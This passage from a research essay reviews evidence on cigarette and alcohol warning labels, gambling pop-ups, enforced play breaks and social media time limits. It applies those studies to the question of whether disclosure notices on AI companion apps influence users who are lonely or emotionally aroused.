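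In the version of the theory that *Why Some but Not Others?* (2025) uses, sexual arousal is a "go" signal, worry about consequences is a "stop" signal, and alcohol makes people attend to the first and ignore the second. Arousal therefore attracts attention itself, so a warning to an aroused person has to stand out more than the arousal does. The stamp in Calgary only had to stand out more than a written story, which is easier.

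*The Effect of Alcohol and Sexual Arousal on Explicit and Implicit Condom Attitudes and Intentions to Use a Condom* (2022) reports a small experiment in which alcohol reduced people's intentions to use a condom and weakened the link between those intentions and their stated attitudes to condoms. Sexual arousal had no detectable effect on intentions and did not detectably weaken the link. This conflicts with the Berkeley study, though with so few participants the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of arousal.

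Loneliness may resemble alcohol even less. The woman in Buffalo is sober and may read as well as ever. The alcohol experiments give good reason to think that a warning can influence someone whose attention is narrow. But if loneliness mainly makes the conversation more valuable to her, a more prominent warning would get her attention without changing her mind.

### Feelings and the size of a risk

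A user may give a warning little weight, even while thinking of it, if she has little emotional reaction to the harm it describes. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) distinguished people's judgment of a risk from their emotional reaction to it. Most theories of choice had assumed that people work out how bad and how likely each outcome would be, and then act on the result. The review brought together evidence that feelings about a risk often differ from this judgment and, when they do, often determine behaviour.

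One reason for the difference is that feelings depend much more on how vividly someone can picture an outcome than on its probability. A passenger can know that flying is safe and still be terrified. Someone can also recognize a risk and feel little fear. At midnight the woman in Buffalo may correctly judge that she will regret losing sleep, but she is only predicting that regret, whereas she already feels the warmth of the conversation.

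In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) tested whether people respond less to probabilities when the outcome is emotional. They gave people a hypothetical choice between cash and a kiss from a favourite film star. Most preferred the cash when either prize was certain, but most preferred the kiss when the chance of getting either was small. The kiss seemed to lose less of its appeal than the cash as the probability fell.

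This demonstration has not replicated. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one attempt to repeat it, by Klein and colleagues in 2018 as part of the Many Labs 2 project. Preferences moved slightly the other way, by 0.08 of a standard deviation. Support for the general idea now has to come from other experiments.

The most detailed of these is *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice* by Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015). They asked 82 students how much they would pay to avoid each of twelve side effects of a medicine, from fatigue to memory loss. Each student then chose between pairs of medicines, for example one with a 15% chance of fever and one with a 10% chance of diarrhoea. The students also chose between pairs of lotteries that replaced each side effect with a loss of the amount they would pay to avoid it. If only the value and the probability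 mattered, the two sets of choices should have matched. They matched in 54.7% of cases, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

Suter and colleagues then compared two explanations. The students might have been using probabilities in a distorted way, or ignoring them altogether. For distorted use, they took a formula from prospect theory, a standard account of how people choose under risk. It turns the stated probability *p* into a decision weight *w*:

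w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

A lower γ (gamma) makes the weight change less as the probability changes, and a higher δ (delta) raises all the weights. The average estimates were γ = 0.49 and δ = 1.72 for money, and γ = 0.34 and δ = 5.58 for side effects. With these averages, cutting the chance of losing money from 10% to 1% reduces its weight by more than half, from 0.37 to 0.15. The same cut in the chance of a side effect reduces its weight by about a quarter, from 0.73 to 0.54.

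The other explanation was the minimax rule, by which people take the medicine with the milder side effect, however likely it is. Among the students who saw the side effects without prices, prospect theory best described 95% when the choice was about money. When it was about side effects, prospect theory best described only 29% and the minimax rule 31%, so some people do seem to ignore probability. Neither fitted the remaining 40%, the largest group. Adding each student's own price next to the side effect made little difference.

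The outcomes in this experiment were emotional, but the researchers did not put the students in an emotional state, so the results bear more on what a warning should contain than on when someone should read it. The students gave unpleasant side effects more weight than equivalent losses of money. A warning that made dependence on a companion app easy to picture could have the same effect, and a user might then avoid the app because of a harm she was very unlikely to suffer. Graphic cigarette labels, which also work partly through emotion, raise a similar concern. The European Commission wants users to calibrate their trust, which is harder if they respond to the image of a harm and ignore its probability.

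### Predictions for companion warnings

A trial with users of companion apps could separate these explanations by varying timing and vividness together. Researchers would randomly assign lonely and calm users to see a plain or vivid notice, either while typing or during a pause. They would then check whether users remembered the notice, what they considered when the app offered an upgrade, and whether they accepted. The table gives the predicted effect of the notice on lonely users compared with calm ones.

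| Why lonely users might disregard notices | Plain notice while typing | Plain notice in a pause | Vivid notice in a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are busy | Same | Same | Same |
| Their attention is narrow | Weaker | Weaker | As strong or stronger |
| The conversation is worth more to them | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker |

If users neglect the notice only because they are busy, both lonely and calm users should use it more when it appears during a pause. If a vivid notice influenced lonely users more than calm ones, that would repeat the Calgary result and be strong evidence against step 4. If lonely users remembered the vivid notice, said they had considered it and still accepted the upgrade more often than calm users, the likelier explanation would be how much they value the conversation.

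The content of a warning needs to be tested separately. Judging by the experiment with the bold clause, "this companion is a program" should change more decisions on the upgrade screen than at the top of a conversation, even among users who could already recite it. A warning that names a harm, such as finding it hard to stop, should have more effect than New York's proposed phrase "carries a psychological risk". Giving the probability of harm may add less than lawmakers hope. If an emotional harm makes people ignore probability, a warning that one user in ten becomes dependent will have no more effect than a warning that one in a hundred does. If people only distort probability, the higher figure should still have more effect, but the difference should be smaller than it would be for a loss of money.

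## What warning labels on tobacco and alcohol achieve

More than 120 countries require picture warnings on cigarette packs, usually a photograph of a diseased organ or an ill person beside a line of text. These are in-the-moment messages, because smokers normally pick up the pack when they want a cigarette. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2015) estimates that a pack-a-day smoker may see the warning 7,300 times a year.

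Picture warnings have led some smokers to try to quit but have hardly changed their beliefs about the risks. The evidence on alcohol labels is more limited, and the best sign that they can reduce drinking comes from one town in northern Canada.

### Experiments on a screen

Noar and colleagues combined 37 experiments that compared picture warnings with text warnings. These covered 48 separate samples and 33,613 people. The table gives the average difference in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

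| Outcome | Picture warnings compared with text |
|---|---|
| Attracting attention | 0.79 higher |
| Fear, disgust and other negative feelings | 0.54 higher |
| Intention to quit | 0.54 higher |
| Irritation at being pushed | 0.50 higher |
| Craving for a cigarette | 0.08 lower |
| Memory for the text | No clear difference |
| Belief that smoking is likely to harm them | No clear difference |

These experiments show how people react to a warning but very little about what they do afterwards. In 36 of the 37, people answered questions immediately after seeing the warnings, often on a computer screen, and they had usually seen each warning only once. Smokers who say in a laboratory that they intend to quit may not do so, and only one experiment measured smoking.

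Study design also affects the measured difference between picture and text warnings. People who saw both kinds rated the pictures 1.37 standard deviations more motivating than the text, but the difference was only 0.51 when separate groups each saw one kind. A regulator who shows companion users two notices side by side and asks which would work better is likely to overestimate the difference in the same way.

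### Warnings on smokers' own packs

*Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (2016) provides the strongest evidence that picture warnings change behaviour. Brewer, Hall and colleagues randomly assigned 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina to picture or text warnings. Each week for four weeks, the smokers brought in about eight days' supply of their own cigarettes, and staff labelled the packs. The text group got one of the existing US warnings on the side of the pack, while the picture group got a warning covering the top half of the front and back.

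During the trial, 40% of the picture group tried to quit for at least a day, compared with 34% of the text group. By the end, 5.7% of the picture group had not smoked for a week, compared with 3.8% of the text group. For every 17 smokers shown pictures instead of text, about one more tried to quit, and for every 53, about one more had gone a week without smoking. These effects are small, but labels cost little and reach every smoker.

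Brewer and colleagues relied on smokers' own reports and did not check them with saliva tests. The picture warnings were also larger and more prominent than the text warnings, so the trial can't separate the effect of the pictures from that of their size and position. The volunteers may have been keener to quit than most smokers, since about a quarter had tried in the month before the trial.

A San Diego trial of 357 daily smokers who were not ready to quit found no effect of pack design on smoking. The trial, reported in *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers’ Cognitions* (Strong, Pierce and colleagues, 2021), had participants buy cigarettes through a study website for three months. One group received its usual packs, another received packs without branding, and the third received packs with Australian picture warnings, including one of a gangrenous foot.

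The picture warnings made smokers think about quitting more often. On a four-point scale, the frequency of these thoughts rose by up to 0.60 in the picture group and 0.34 in the group with its usual packs. The picture group also began to find its cigarettes less satisfying. But after three months all three groups had cut down by about two cigarettes a day, and saliva tests showed no difference between them. After a year, 78% of the picture group still smoked daily, compared with 76% of the usual-pack group.

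The pictures did make smokers more likely to hide their packs. In *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Pack–Hiding Behavior Among Smokers*, Pierce, Kealey and colleagues (2022) asked participants by text message whether they had kept the pack out of sight. The share who did so at least some of the time rose from 41% to 57% in the picture group and did not change significantly in the others. A month after the picture group went back to its usual packs, the share had returned to its original level.

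The increase in hiding took about four weeks to develop. Pierce and colleagues suspect that smokers hid the pictures because comments from other people built up. If disgust had been the reason, hiding should have increased at once. In the final questionnaire, the unusual experience that the picture group mentioned most often was a bad reaction to the pack from family, friends or others nearby.

The San Diego result is compatible with Brewer's. With fewer than 130 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a six-point difference in quit attempts. The true odds of quitting for a month could have been anywhere from a third to nearly four times those in the usual-pack group. Many participants also smoked cigarettes they hadn't bought through the study. Still, people who are not ready to quit may well respond less to a warning, which matters for any policy that tries to reach them.

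Smaller trials have also found little change in smoking. Evans, Peters and colleagues (2015), in *Graphic Warning Labels Elicit Affective and Thoughtful Responses from Smokers*, gave 293 smokers free cigarettes and counted the filters they returned. The picture and text groups smoked similar amounts over four weeks. Stone, Mercincavage and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of cigarette package colors and warning labels*, found no difference among 180 Marlboro smokers, who also got free cigarettes. These smokers smoked roughly three more cigarettes a day than before, whichever warning they saw. The free cigarettes may have hidden a small effect of the warnings in both trials, unlike in Brewer's trial, where participants had to supply their own.

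Practical advice seems to help. In *Self-reported attention and responses to cigarette package labels*, Lambert, Ferguson and colleagues (2024) ran a two-week trial with 356 smokers, comparing text-only warnings with picture warnings, leaflets inside the pack, and both together. The leaflets described the benefits of quitting and gave tips on how to do it. Compared with the text-only group, smokers who got both pictures and leaflets more often reported that the labels had made them forgo a cigarette. Neither pictures nor leaflets alone had a clear effect on this. A telephone number for a quitting service may do less than a leaflet. Evans and colleagues printed one on some of their labels but dropped it after no participant called.

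A 2025 trial, *Little Cigar and Cigarillo Graphic Health Warnings and Quitting Behaviors*, extended the result to small cigars. It assigned 1,029 users, recruited online, to picture warnings, the existing text warnings or no warnings. About 40% of the picture group reported trying to quit, compared with about 30% of both the text group and the group that saw no warnings.

### Comparing countries

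National studies can follow millions of smokers for years, which no trial has done, but it is hard to tell what caused any change they find. *Global Evidence on the Association between Cigarette Graphic Warning Labels...* (Ngo, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) used data from 75 countries between 2007 and 2014. After adjustment for factors such as price and income, people in countries with picture warnings smoked between 230 and 287 fewer cigarettes a year than people elsewhere, compared with an average of 1,487.

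Countries that adopted picture warnings may already have differed from others in ways the adjustments missed, so Ngo and colleagues also compared each country with itself before and after it introduced the warnings. The difference shrank to about 90 cigarettes a year and was no longer statistically significant. In the same comparison, a price one dollar higher per pack, adjusted for differences in the cost of living, was still associated with about 155 fewer cigarettes per person. This suggests that warnings are a weaker policy than a substantial tax, although the effect of prices is easier to detect because they change more often than labels do.

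Brewer and colleagues list other problems with before-and-after studies. Governments often introduce warnings together with other measures, such as smoking bans, and smoking may already have been falling. Researchers can compare the country with a neighbour that did not change its warnings, but the neighbour may differ in other ways. Ngo and colleagues describe one such comparison, which found that smoking fell in Canada relative to the United States after Canada introduced picture warnings. That is evidence that the warnings worked only if Canadian smoking would otherwise have followed the American trend.

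### Changing behaviour without changing beliefs

In Brewer's trial, fear was higher in the picture group (2.4 out of 5) than in the text group (1.8). But at the end of the trial, both groups rated their likelihood of being harmed by smoking at 3.4 out of 5. This belief had plenty of room to rise and didn't, so the data don't support the obvious explanation that the pictures worked by convincing people smoking was more dangerous than they had thought.

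*Understanding Why Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings Increase Quit Attempts* (Brewer, Parada and colleagues, 2019) is a later analysis of what linked the pictures to quit attempts in the same trial. The pictures increased attention, emotional reactions and conversations, and made smokers more likely to avoid looking at the warnings. They changed almost no beliefs or attitudes. Hall (2017) found in the same data that the pictures strengthened intentions to quit through negative feelings rather than perceived risk.

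This fits the distinction between knowing about a risk and giving it weight. Nearly every smoker has heard that smoking kills. The pictures seem to have given that knowledge more weight, perhaps by bringing it to mind more often. If the warnings had been judged by a survey of smokers' beliefs, they would have appeared to achieve nothing, even though they led more people to try to quit. A survey of AI companion users could mislead in the same way, since most already know they are talking to a machine and a notice can add little to that knowledge.

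It is disputed whether a warning that works by upsetting people counts as informing them. A US appeals court blocked an earlier set of picture warnings in 2012, partly because it considered them "unabashed attempts to evoke emotion". Evans and colleagues argue that emotion can help people use information. In their account, an unpleasant picture draws smokers' attention to the risk, so they read the warning more closely and find it more believable.

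Their trial supports the first part of this account. Smokers who saw pictures reported reading the labels more closely, and at the end they recalled about five details from them, compared with four for the text group. The evidence for the rest is weaker, because the groups did not differ significantly in perceived risk, intention to quit or the number of smoking-related diseases they could name. Smokers who felt worse about smoking tended to see more risk and have stronger intentions to quit, but they may already have been worried before the trial.

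Evans and colleagues added a sentence to some of the picture warnings, stating that every cigarette increases the smoker's risk of the disease shown. Smokers found these labels less credible than the shorter ones. Adding several sentences about emotional dependence to a companion's notice might provoke a similar reaction, so the longer notice would be worth testing first.

Labels can teach people about health risks when the information is new. *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products* (Pang, Saleme and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 35 studies that followed people over time. In one, Canadians became more likely to know that smoking causes blindness and bladder cancer after these facts appeared on packs. When Canada removed the warnings about carbon monoxide and impotence, awareness of both fell. Australians also learned from their packs that smoking causes blindness.

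New York's reminder is neither new to most users nor likely to upset them. A dependency-risk disclosure might be both.

The social effects of cigarette warnings would be harder to reproduce. Smokers in Brewer's picture group averaged 1.8 conversations about the warnings in the final week, compared with 1.2 in the text group, and these conversations may have encouraged some smokers to quit. Friends can see a cigarette pack on a table, but the woman in Buffalo reads her notice alone on her phone at midnight, so nobody is likely to ask her about it.

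### Wear-out through repetition

Warnings lose some of their effect as people get used to them. A review by Pang and colleagues found this whatever the format of the warning. In one study they reviewed, both the Canadian picture warnings and the American text warnings became less effective over the years. The picture warnings lost more of their effect but remained more effective throughout, because they had been much more effective at the start.

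Changing the warnings from time to time may not be enough to prevent this. Another study in the review followed smokers in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, and the effect of the warnings declined in all three. Alternating between two sets of warnings did not appear to slow the decline, but making them larger may have helped. In India, users' responses to the warnings on smokeless tobacco did not measurably improve after pictures of disease replaced a symbolic scorpion.

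These studies mostly measure whether smokers say they notice the warnings and think about them, so they don't show that the effect on smoking fades at the same rate. They may also overstate the decline, because smokers who respond strongly to a warning are more likely to quit, and those who remain for the next survey are the ones it affected least. Brewer's trial lasted only four weeks, which is too short to show whether the effect on smoking fades.

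The New York reminder will appear less often than a cigarette warning, but it will be one short sentence with no picture. Operators may legally vary the wording, but judging by the tobacco studies, this alone would probably not keep users reading it for long.

### The American alcohol label

Since November 1989, every container of alcohol sold in the United States has had to carry a text warning. It says that women should not drink during pregnancy because of the risk of birth defects, and that alcohol impairs driving and may cause health problems. Most people already knew this, and the label is small.

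Researchers in the 1990s found that awareness of the US alcohol warning label grew for several years, especially among young people and heavier drinkers, who see the most bottles. They found no clear change in how much Americans drank. People who had seen the label were more likely to report that they had decided not to drive after drinking, but this is only a correlation, since frequent drinkers have more chances both to see a label and to make that decision.

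In the most informative work, Janet Hankin and colleagues studied women who attended an antenatal clinic in Detroit before and after the label appeared. Lighter drinkers began to drink slightly less about seven months after its introduction, but heavier drinkers, whose babies were at greater risk, did not. A label can therefore lower average drinking without helping the people it is most meant to protect. The same could happen with companion notices if casual users heed them and dependent users don't.

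Opponents of labels have used these weak results. *Why Canadians deserve to have mandated health and standard drink information labels* reports that Canada's health minister opposed a labelling bill in 1996, arguing that there was no evidence that labels worked. The alcohol industry had lobbied members of parliament by selectively citing the American experience. But results from a small text label about familiar risks are poor evidence of what a large label with new information could do.

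### The Yukon experiment

*Testing Alcohol Labels as a Tool to Communicate Cancer Risk to Drinkers* describes the design of a study meant to be a better test. The only government-owned liquor store in Whitehorse, the capital of Canada's Yukon territory, was to put new labels on nearly all its containers for eight months. Two stores in Yellowknife, in the neighbouring Northwest Territories, would keep their usual labels for comparison. Both places had used text warnings about drinking in pregnancy since 1991.

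The new labels were large and bright yellow with a red border, and the store was to rotate three of them. One warned that alcohol can cause cancer, including breast and colon cancer, another gave Canada's low-risk drinking guidelines, and the third told customers how many standard drinks the container held. Most customers would not have known about the cancer link. *Improving Knowledge that Alcohol Can Cause Cancer is Associated with Consumer Support* reports that only about a quarter of participants knew of it beforehand.

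The store used the labels for only a month, from 20 November to 19 December 2017, and stopped after the alcohol industry objected. According to *Alcohol Health Warning Labels*, a review of the research, the industry claimed that Yukon had no authority to require the labels, that they violated manufacturers' freedom of expression, and that they were false and defamatory. None of these claims was considered to have legal merit, according to the review. The territory agreed in February 2018 to resume the study, as *News Media and the Influence of the Alcohol Industry* recounts, but the cancer warning did not return.

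In 2020, Jinhui Zhao and other members of the research team reported that sales of labelled products fell by about 6.6% per person, while sales of unlabelled products rose by about 6.9%. The unlabelled products were mainly single-serve beer and cider, which made up roughly 3% of sales according to *Examining the Impact of Alcohol Labels on Awareness and Knowledge*. Their increase was therefore only about 0.2% of total sales, so very few customers can have switched to them to avoid the labels.

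This is the best evidence that alcohol labels can reduce drinking, but it comes from one store, and the researchers could not assign towns at random. Sales fell further after the new labels came off, which could mean that the labels had a lasting effect or that something else was reducing sales in Whitehorse. People may also have learned more about the cancer risk from news coverage of the dispute with the industry than from the labels. Because the cancer warning was in use so briefly, the result is better evidence about the effects of drinking guidelines and standard-drink information than about the effects of frightening information.

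### Recent trials and laws

Randomised trials of alcohol labels show the same gap between stated and actual choices as the early research on tobacco. In a 2021 online experiment, Natasha Clarke and colleagues asked roughly 6,000 people which drink they would choose. About three-quarters chose an alcoholic drink when there were no warnings, and a little over half did when the drinks carried a picture and text about cancer. In a trial the team published in 2023, several hundred drinkers shopped in an online supermarket, and similar warnings did not clearly reduce how much alcohol they selected or bought.

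Ireland has adopted the most extensive legal requirements for alcohol labels. Regulations signed in 2023 require every container to warn that alcohol causes liver disease and is directly linked to fatal cancers, and to carry a pregnancy warning and list calories and alcohol content. The rules were to apply from May 2026, but in July 2025 the government postponed them to September 2028, citing uncertainty about trade. Until then, researchers can't make the national before-and-after comparison they had hoped for.

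US Surgeon General Vivek Murthy called in January 2025 for a cancer warning on alcohol. He could not require one, because Congress set the label's wording by statute in 1988 and only Congress can change it.

### Craving and drunkenness when people see the label

None of these trials tested whether a warning works differently on a person who is craving a cigarette or is already drunk. In the experiments that Noar and colleagues combined, researchers measured craving in only two samples, and only to see whether a warning had reduced it.

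Other trials came close to testing this but did not. Strong and colleagues texted participants twice a day to ask, among other things, whether their last cigarette had relieved their craving. They combined the answers with those about taste and satisfaction, and did not ask how strong the craving had been when the smoker looked at the pack. Evans and colleagues deliberately kept cigarette packs out of sight while people answered their questions. Stone and colleagues breath-tested people at the first session and excluded anyone who had been drinking.

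A further problem with the alcohol studies is that a customer may read a label while sober in the shop and again at home after three glasses. The Yukon sales figures mostly reflect decisions made before drinking, so they can't show whether the labels led anyone who was already drinking to drink less. The hand stamps in Calgary bars are still the closest test of a warning on drunk people, but they were about condom use rather than drinking.

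Tobacco research therefore bears only indirectly on step 4 of the argument under test, that disclosures inform people little in a hot state. But it gives some reason to doubt the stronger claim that a warning seen in a hot state has no effect. Smokers mostly take out the pack when they want a cigarette, so those in Brewer's trial must often have seen the pictures during at least a mild craving, and the pictures still led more people to try to quit.

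The picture warnings may have increased quit attempts without stopping people at the moment of craving. Brewer and colleagues also asked how often smokers had gone without a cigarette they were about to smoke. In the last week, the picture group reported an average of 2.7 times and the text group 2.5. But the gap had been about the same before the trial, at 2.1 times against 1.9. For recent quit attempts, the two groups had been almost equal before the trial, and a difference did emerge. One explanation is that smokers saw the warnings while craving, smoked anyway, and decided later, when calm, to quit.

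Researchers could test this explanation quite easily. The smokers in Lambert's trial already recorded every cigarette on a phone, so they could also have recorded how much they wanted it and whether they had looked at the warning. Researchers could then see whether strong cravings weakened the warning's effect at that moment, and whether people who had seen the warning while craving a cigarette were more likely to try to quit the next day.

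If the explanation is right, the effect researchers find from a companion app's notice will depend on when they measure it. The woman in Buffalo might read the notice at midnight, keep talking until one, and set a lock on the app at breakfast. A study that recorded only whether she closed the app right after reading the notice would count it as a failure.

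## Messages and delays during gambling and social media use

Online gambling and social media resemble AI companions more than cigarettes do. Both are absorbing, and a session has no natural end. The company records what each user does, so it can show a message after an hour of unbroken play or a run of losses, whereas a cigarette maker prints the same warning on every pack. The company also usually earns more if the user ignores the message.

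This conflict of interest may affect how companies present warnings. *Nudge versus sludge in gambling warning labels* (Newall, Walasek and colleagues, 2022) found that online operators in the United Kingdom mostly put compulsory warnings in small type, in confusing formats and on obscure help screens. In *‘Out of sight, out of mind’*, gamblers in German focus groups remembered such information only vaguely and thought it was small and hard to notice.

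A pop-up is much harder to miss than a fixed notice, because the player usually has to close it before carrying on. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes an experiment with 92 students at gambling machines. Of those who saw pop-ups, 83% could recall the message without help, compared with 16% of those who saw a fixed notice. If pop-ups fail to change behaviour, it is probably not because people overlook them.

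### Pop-ups on real accounts

In 2011, an online gambling company introduced a pop-up that appeared after 1,000 consecutive slot games, or about an hour of play. It told players how many games they had played and asked whether they wanted to continue. Auer and Griffiths later wrote a longer version, described in *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* (2015). It also said that few people play so many games, that the chance of winning doesn't rise with time, and that a break often helps.

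Under the original message, 75 of the 11,232 sessions that reached 1,000 games ended there (0.67%). Under the longer one, 169 of 11,878 did (about 1.4%). The pop-ups almost certainly caused these exits, since hardly anyone had stopped at exactly 1,000 games before the company introduced them. But with the better wording, only about one more session in 130 ended there. Most players who stopped ignored the same message on another occasion. The study compared two periods and did not assign players at random, though the text was the only part of the pop-up that changed.

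Two randomised experiments in Denmark found no detectable benefit. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Do Behaviorally Informed Pop-Up Messages Curb Problematic Gambling Behavior?* (2023) describes the experiments, which involved 14,153 players on a casino site and a betting site. One group saw an hourly "reality check" that listed their playing time, wins and losses and had a log-out button. Other groups saw advice on healthy gambling, a fortnightly statement of their results, or a single warning that they were playing more than average and that their play had recently increased.

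None of these messages significantly changed how much people bet, how long they played or how many bets they placed, compared with a group that saw none. The same was true among the quarter of players who had bet the most beforehand. The reality check is the closest gambling equivalent of New York's three-hour reminder, and it was more frequent and more personal. Both companies had already been using the reality check, and players did not gamble more when they stopped seeing it.

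The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority partly blames the setting, because gambling sites are full of information and companies design them to hold attention. Its researchers had also made the pop-ups easy to dismiss and kept them away from important moments such as payments. A message at the point of payment might do more. The researchers excluded the top 1% of players by turnover, so the experiments don't show how the heaviest gamblers would respond.

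Pooled results are more encouraging. Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions*, combined 18 papers and estimated that the messages changed behaviour by about half a standard deviation. Most of the experiments took place in laboratories, often with students. Several tested reminders of a spending limit that the gambler had already set, so the limit itself may explain part of the effect. Only two followed participants up, one for a week and the other for two weeks.

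A standardised effect can also make a rare response look common. In Auer and Griffiths's study, one of the 18, the longer message doubled the odds of stopping, which they converted to a standardised effect of 0.42. But more than 98% of the sessions carried on after the pop-up, and that percentage is more useful to a regulator than the standardised effect.

An hour of unbroken slot games suggests that a player is absorbed, and possibly in a hot state. But these field studies didn't measure what players felt or compare aroused players with calm ones, so they can't show that arousal made the messages fail. One experiment in *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* comes closer to showing this, because warnings reduced the number of spins among players who were winning but not among those who were losing. If losing produces a stronger urge to continue, this result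 supports step 4 of the argument under test, that disclosures inform people little in a hot state. But winning is also exciting, so the experiment didn't compare hot states with cold ones.

### Slogans and intentions

Much of the British gambling industry adopted the slogan "take time to think" in October 2021. Newall, Hayes and colleagues tested it in *Evaluation of the “take time to think” safer gambling message* with online gamblers who had earned a £5 bonus by typing out scrambled letters. The 2,278 participants could keep the money or bet it on an online roulette game. Some saw no slogan, some saw it on the screen throughout, and others also had to close a pop-up showing it that covered the roulette wheel.

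Neither way of showing the slogan credibly changed how much of their money people bet, how fast they played, how many spins they made or whether they asked for information about getting help. The experiment would probably have detected a difference of six percentage points in the share of money bet, but it could have missed a smaller one. An earlier test of the industry's previous slogan, "when the fun stops, stop", also found no credible benefit.

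These results provide little evidence about hot states, because the stakes were small, a quarter of the participants never bet, and half of those who did made no more than four spins. The slogan apparently had no effect even on people who were probably fairly calm. It contains no new facts or guidance on what to think about, so arousal isn't needed to explain its failure.

Results are more encouraging when studies ask about intentions. In *GPRU Safer Gambling Messaging Trial*, Bokobza, Faluvegi and colleagues (2025) showed 4,532 British gamblers a mock gambling site where they could stake imaginary money. Without a message, 21.1% intended to take protective steps in the next three months, compared with 24.5% of those who saw messages presenting such steps as normal for everyone. The researchers treat this result as an upper limit on what the messages would achieve in practice, partly because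 participants had come to answer a survey rather than to gamble.

Showing gamblers their own losses doesn't necessarily help either. In *Information is not enough*, 40 gamblers played a virtual slot machine while pop-ups told them what percentage of their money they had lost, and their gambling did not change. In a French experiment, *Impact of Warning Pop-Up Messages on the Gambling Behavior, Craving, and Cognitions* (Caillon, Grall-Bronnec and colleagues, 2021), 58 people gambled their own money on their favourite sites. Pop-ups with text had no clear effect on the money or time they spent during the session compared with blank ones. Most participants found the interruptions irritating.

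The French experiment tested only the wording, because blank pop-ups also interrupt. The interruption itself could still have had an effect. Alex Bores, the New York legislator, expects the companion reminder to work by interrupting users, so studies of longer interruptions test his reasoning better.

### Enforced breaks

An enforced break stops people from gambling for a fixed time, whatever they think of the accompanying message. It is a third-party limit, one that a company or government sets for the user. But people may spend the break wanting to play. In a laboratory study by Alex Blaszczynski and colleagues, 141 students played simulated blackjack for 15 minutes and then had no break, a three-minute break or an eight-minute one. Craving was higher after three minutes than after no break, and higher still after eight.

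A much larger experiment on a real gambling site found no sign that this craving leads to heavier betting. In *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2021) worked with Norway's state gambling company, Norsk Tipping, which already imposed a 90-second break after an hour of continuous play. They randomly assigned 21,129 players to breaks of different lengths. Some players also got a log-out button or a summary of what they had bet, won and lost that day. This design separates the effect of the wait from the effects of the button and the summary.

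The table shows how much each feature changed the time between the end of the break and the next bet.

| Feature of the break | Change in time before the next bet |
|---|---|
| Log-out button | 24% longer |
| Five minutes instead of 90 seconds | 182% longer |
| Fifteen minutes instead of 90 seconds | 809% longer |
| Summary of money bet, won and lost | No clear difference |

These percentages are less impressive when converted to minutes. After the standard 90-second break, in half of cases the player resumed within 30 seconds. After a 15-minute break, the typical player waited another six and a half minutes, and in a quarter of cases the player stayed away for at least 40 minutes. Including the break, the typical interruption lasted about 21 minutes instead of two. Every group had a break, so the experiment doesn't show whether a 90-second break is better than none.

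When players returned, those who had waited longest bet no more than the others. The researchers inferred craving from betting and did not ask about it, so the wait may still have made these players want to play more, but too weakly to show in their bets.

This suggests that, for the woman in Buffalo, Bores is right about interruption only if the interruption lasts. She can dismiss or ignore New York's notice and finish her sentence. The Danish reality check interrupted players every hour and they carried on as before, whereas a 15-minute interruption gives a person time to do something else.

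The players who seemed keenest to continue also responded to longer breaks. In a further analysis in *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling*, Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2023) divided players by how quickly they had returned after breaks before the experiment. The typical "hurried" player had come back within about ten seconds. Breaks of 15 minutes increased the hurried players' return time by a larger percentage than the unhurried players', although the researchers had expected longer breaks to work less well on the hurried group. The hurried players still came back sooner in absolute terms, and because their return times had been so short, even a large percentage increase added little time.

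Longer breaks also led more people to log out, and those who logged out stayed away longest. Some had probably decided to stop anyway, so the button can't explain all of that difference. But a button makes it easier to act on that decision, and the random comparison in the table suggests that it has a small effect of its own.

Most of the benefit disappeared when the five-week experiment ended and the 90-second breaks returned. Only players who had been through more than nine 15-minute breaks kept taking noticeably longer pauses. The breaks seem to have worked mainly by interrupting play rather than by teaching people to gamble differently. About 97% of players in every group were still gambling with the company afterwards, so longer breaks did not drive customers away.

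An hour's break had a larger effect in Britain, though the study was not randomised. Auer and Griffiths (2022), in *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, examined an online casino company that began to block players for 60 minutes after their tenth deposit in a day. Among players who reached ten deposits, the share who made no more that day rose from 27% before the change to 68% after it. Ten deposits in a day is a fairly good sign that someone finds it hard to stop, so this is some of the best evidence that a delay can work on such people.

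Players who had lost the most before the break were no more likely than the others to deposit again that day. This is reassuring, since a forced wait might have made them more eager to win the money back. Players whose break began between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. were more likely to deposit again. They may have been more determined, but they also had more time to deposit, because the study counted deposits only until the following midnight.

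By the next day, the benefit had gone. The share who deposited was 58% before the company introduced the break and 59% afterwards, and the share who placed a bet rose from 66% to 71%. Some people may therefore have postponed their gambling. The study also couldn't detect anyone who spent the hour on a rival site.

### Prompts and waits on social media

Social media companies also use time prompts, but they have published little about the effects. In 2023 TikTok gave teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day, which they could exceed by entering a code. NPR and Kentucky Public Radio reported in October 2024 that, according to internal documents quoted in a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky, the limit reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. One executive described the app's videos encouraging people to take a break as a good talking point but not altogether effective.

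The state chose which documents to quote, and the reports don't explain how TikTok tested the tool. Still, TikTok itself recorded the reduction of a minute and a half, which is an unflattering result for its own product. The figure also fits the Danish result, since in both cases people could carry on almost at once.

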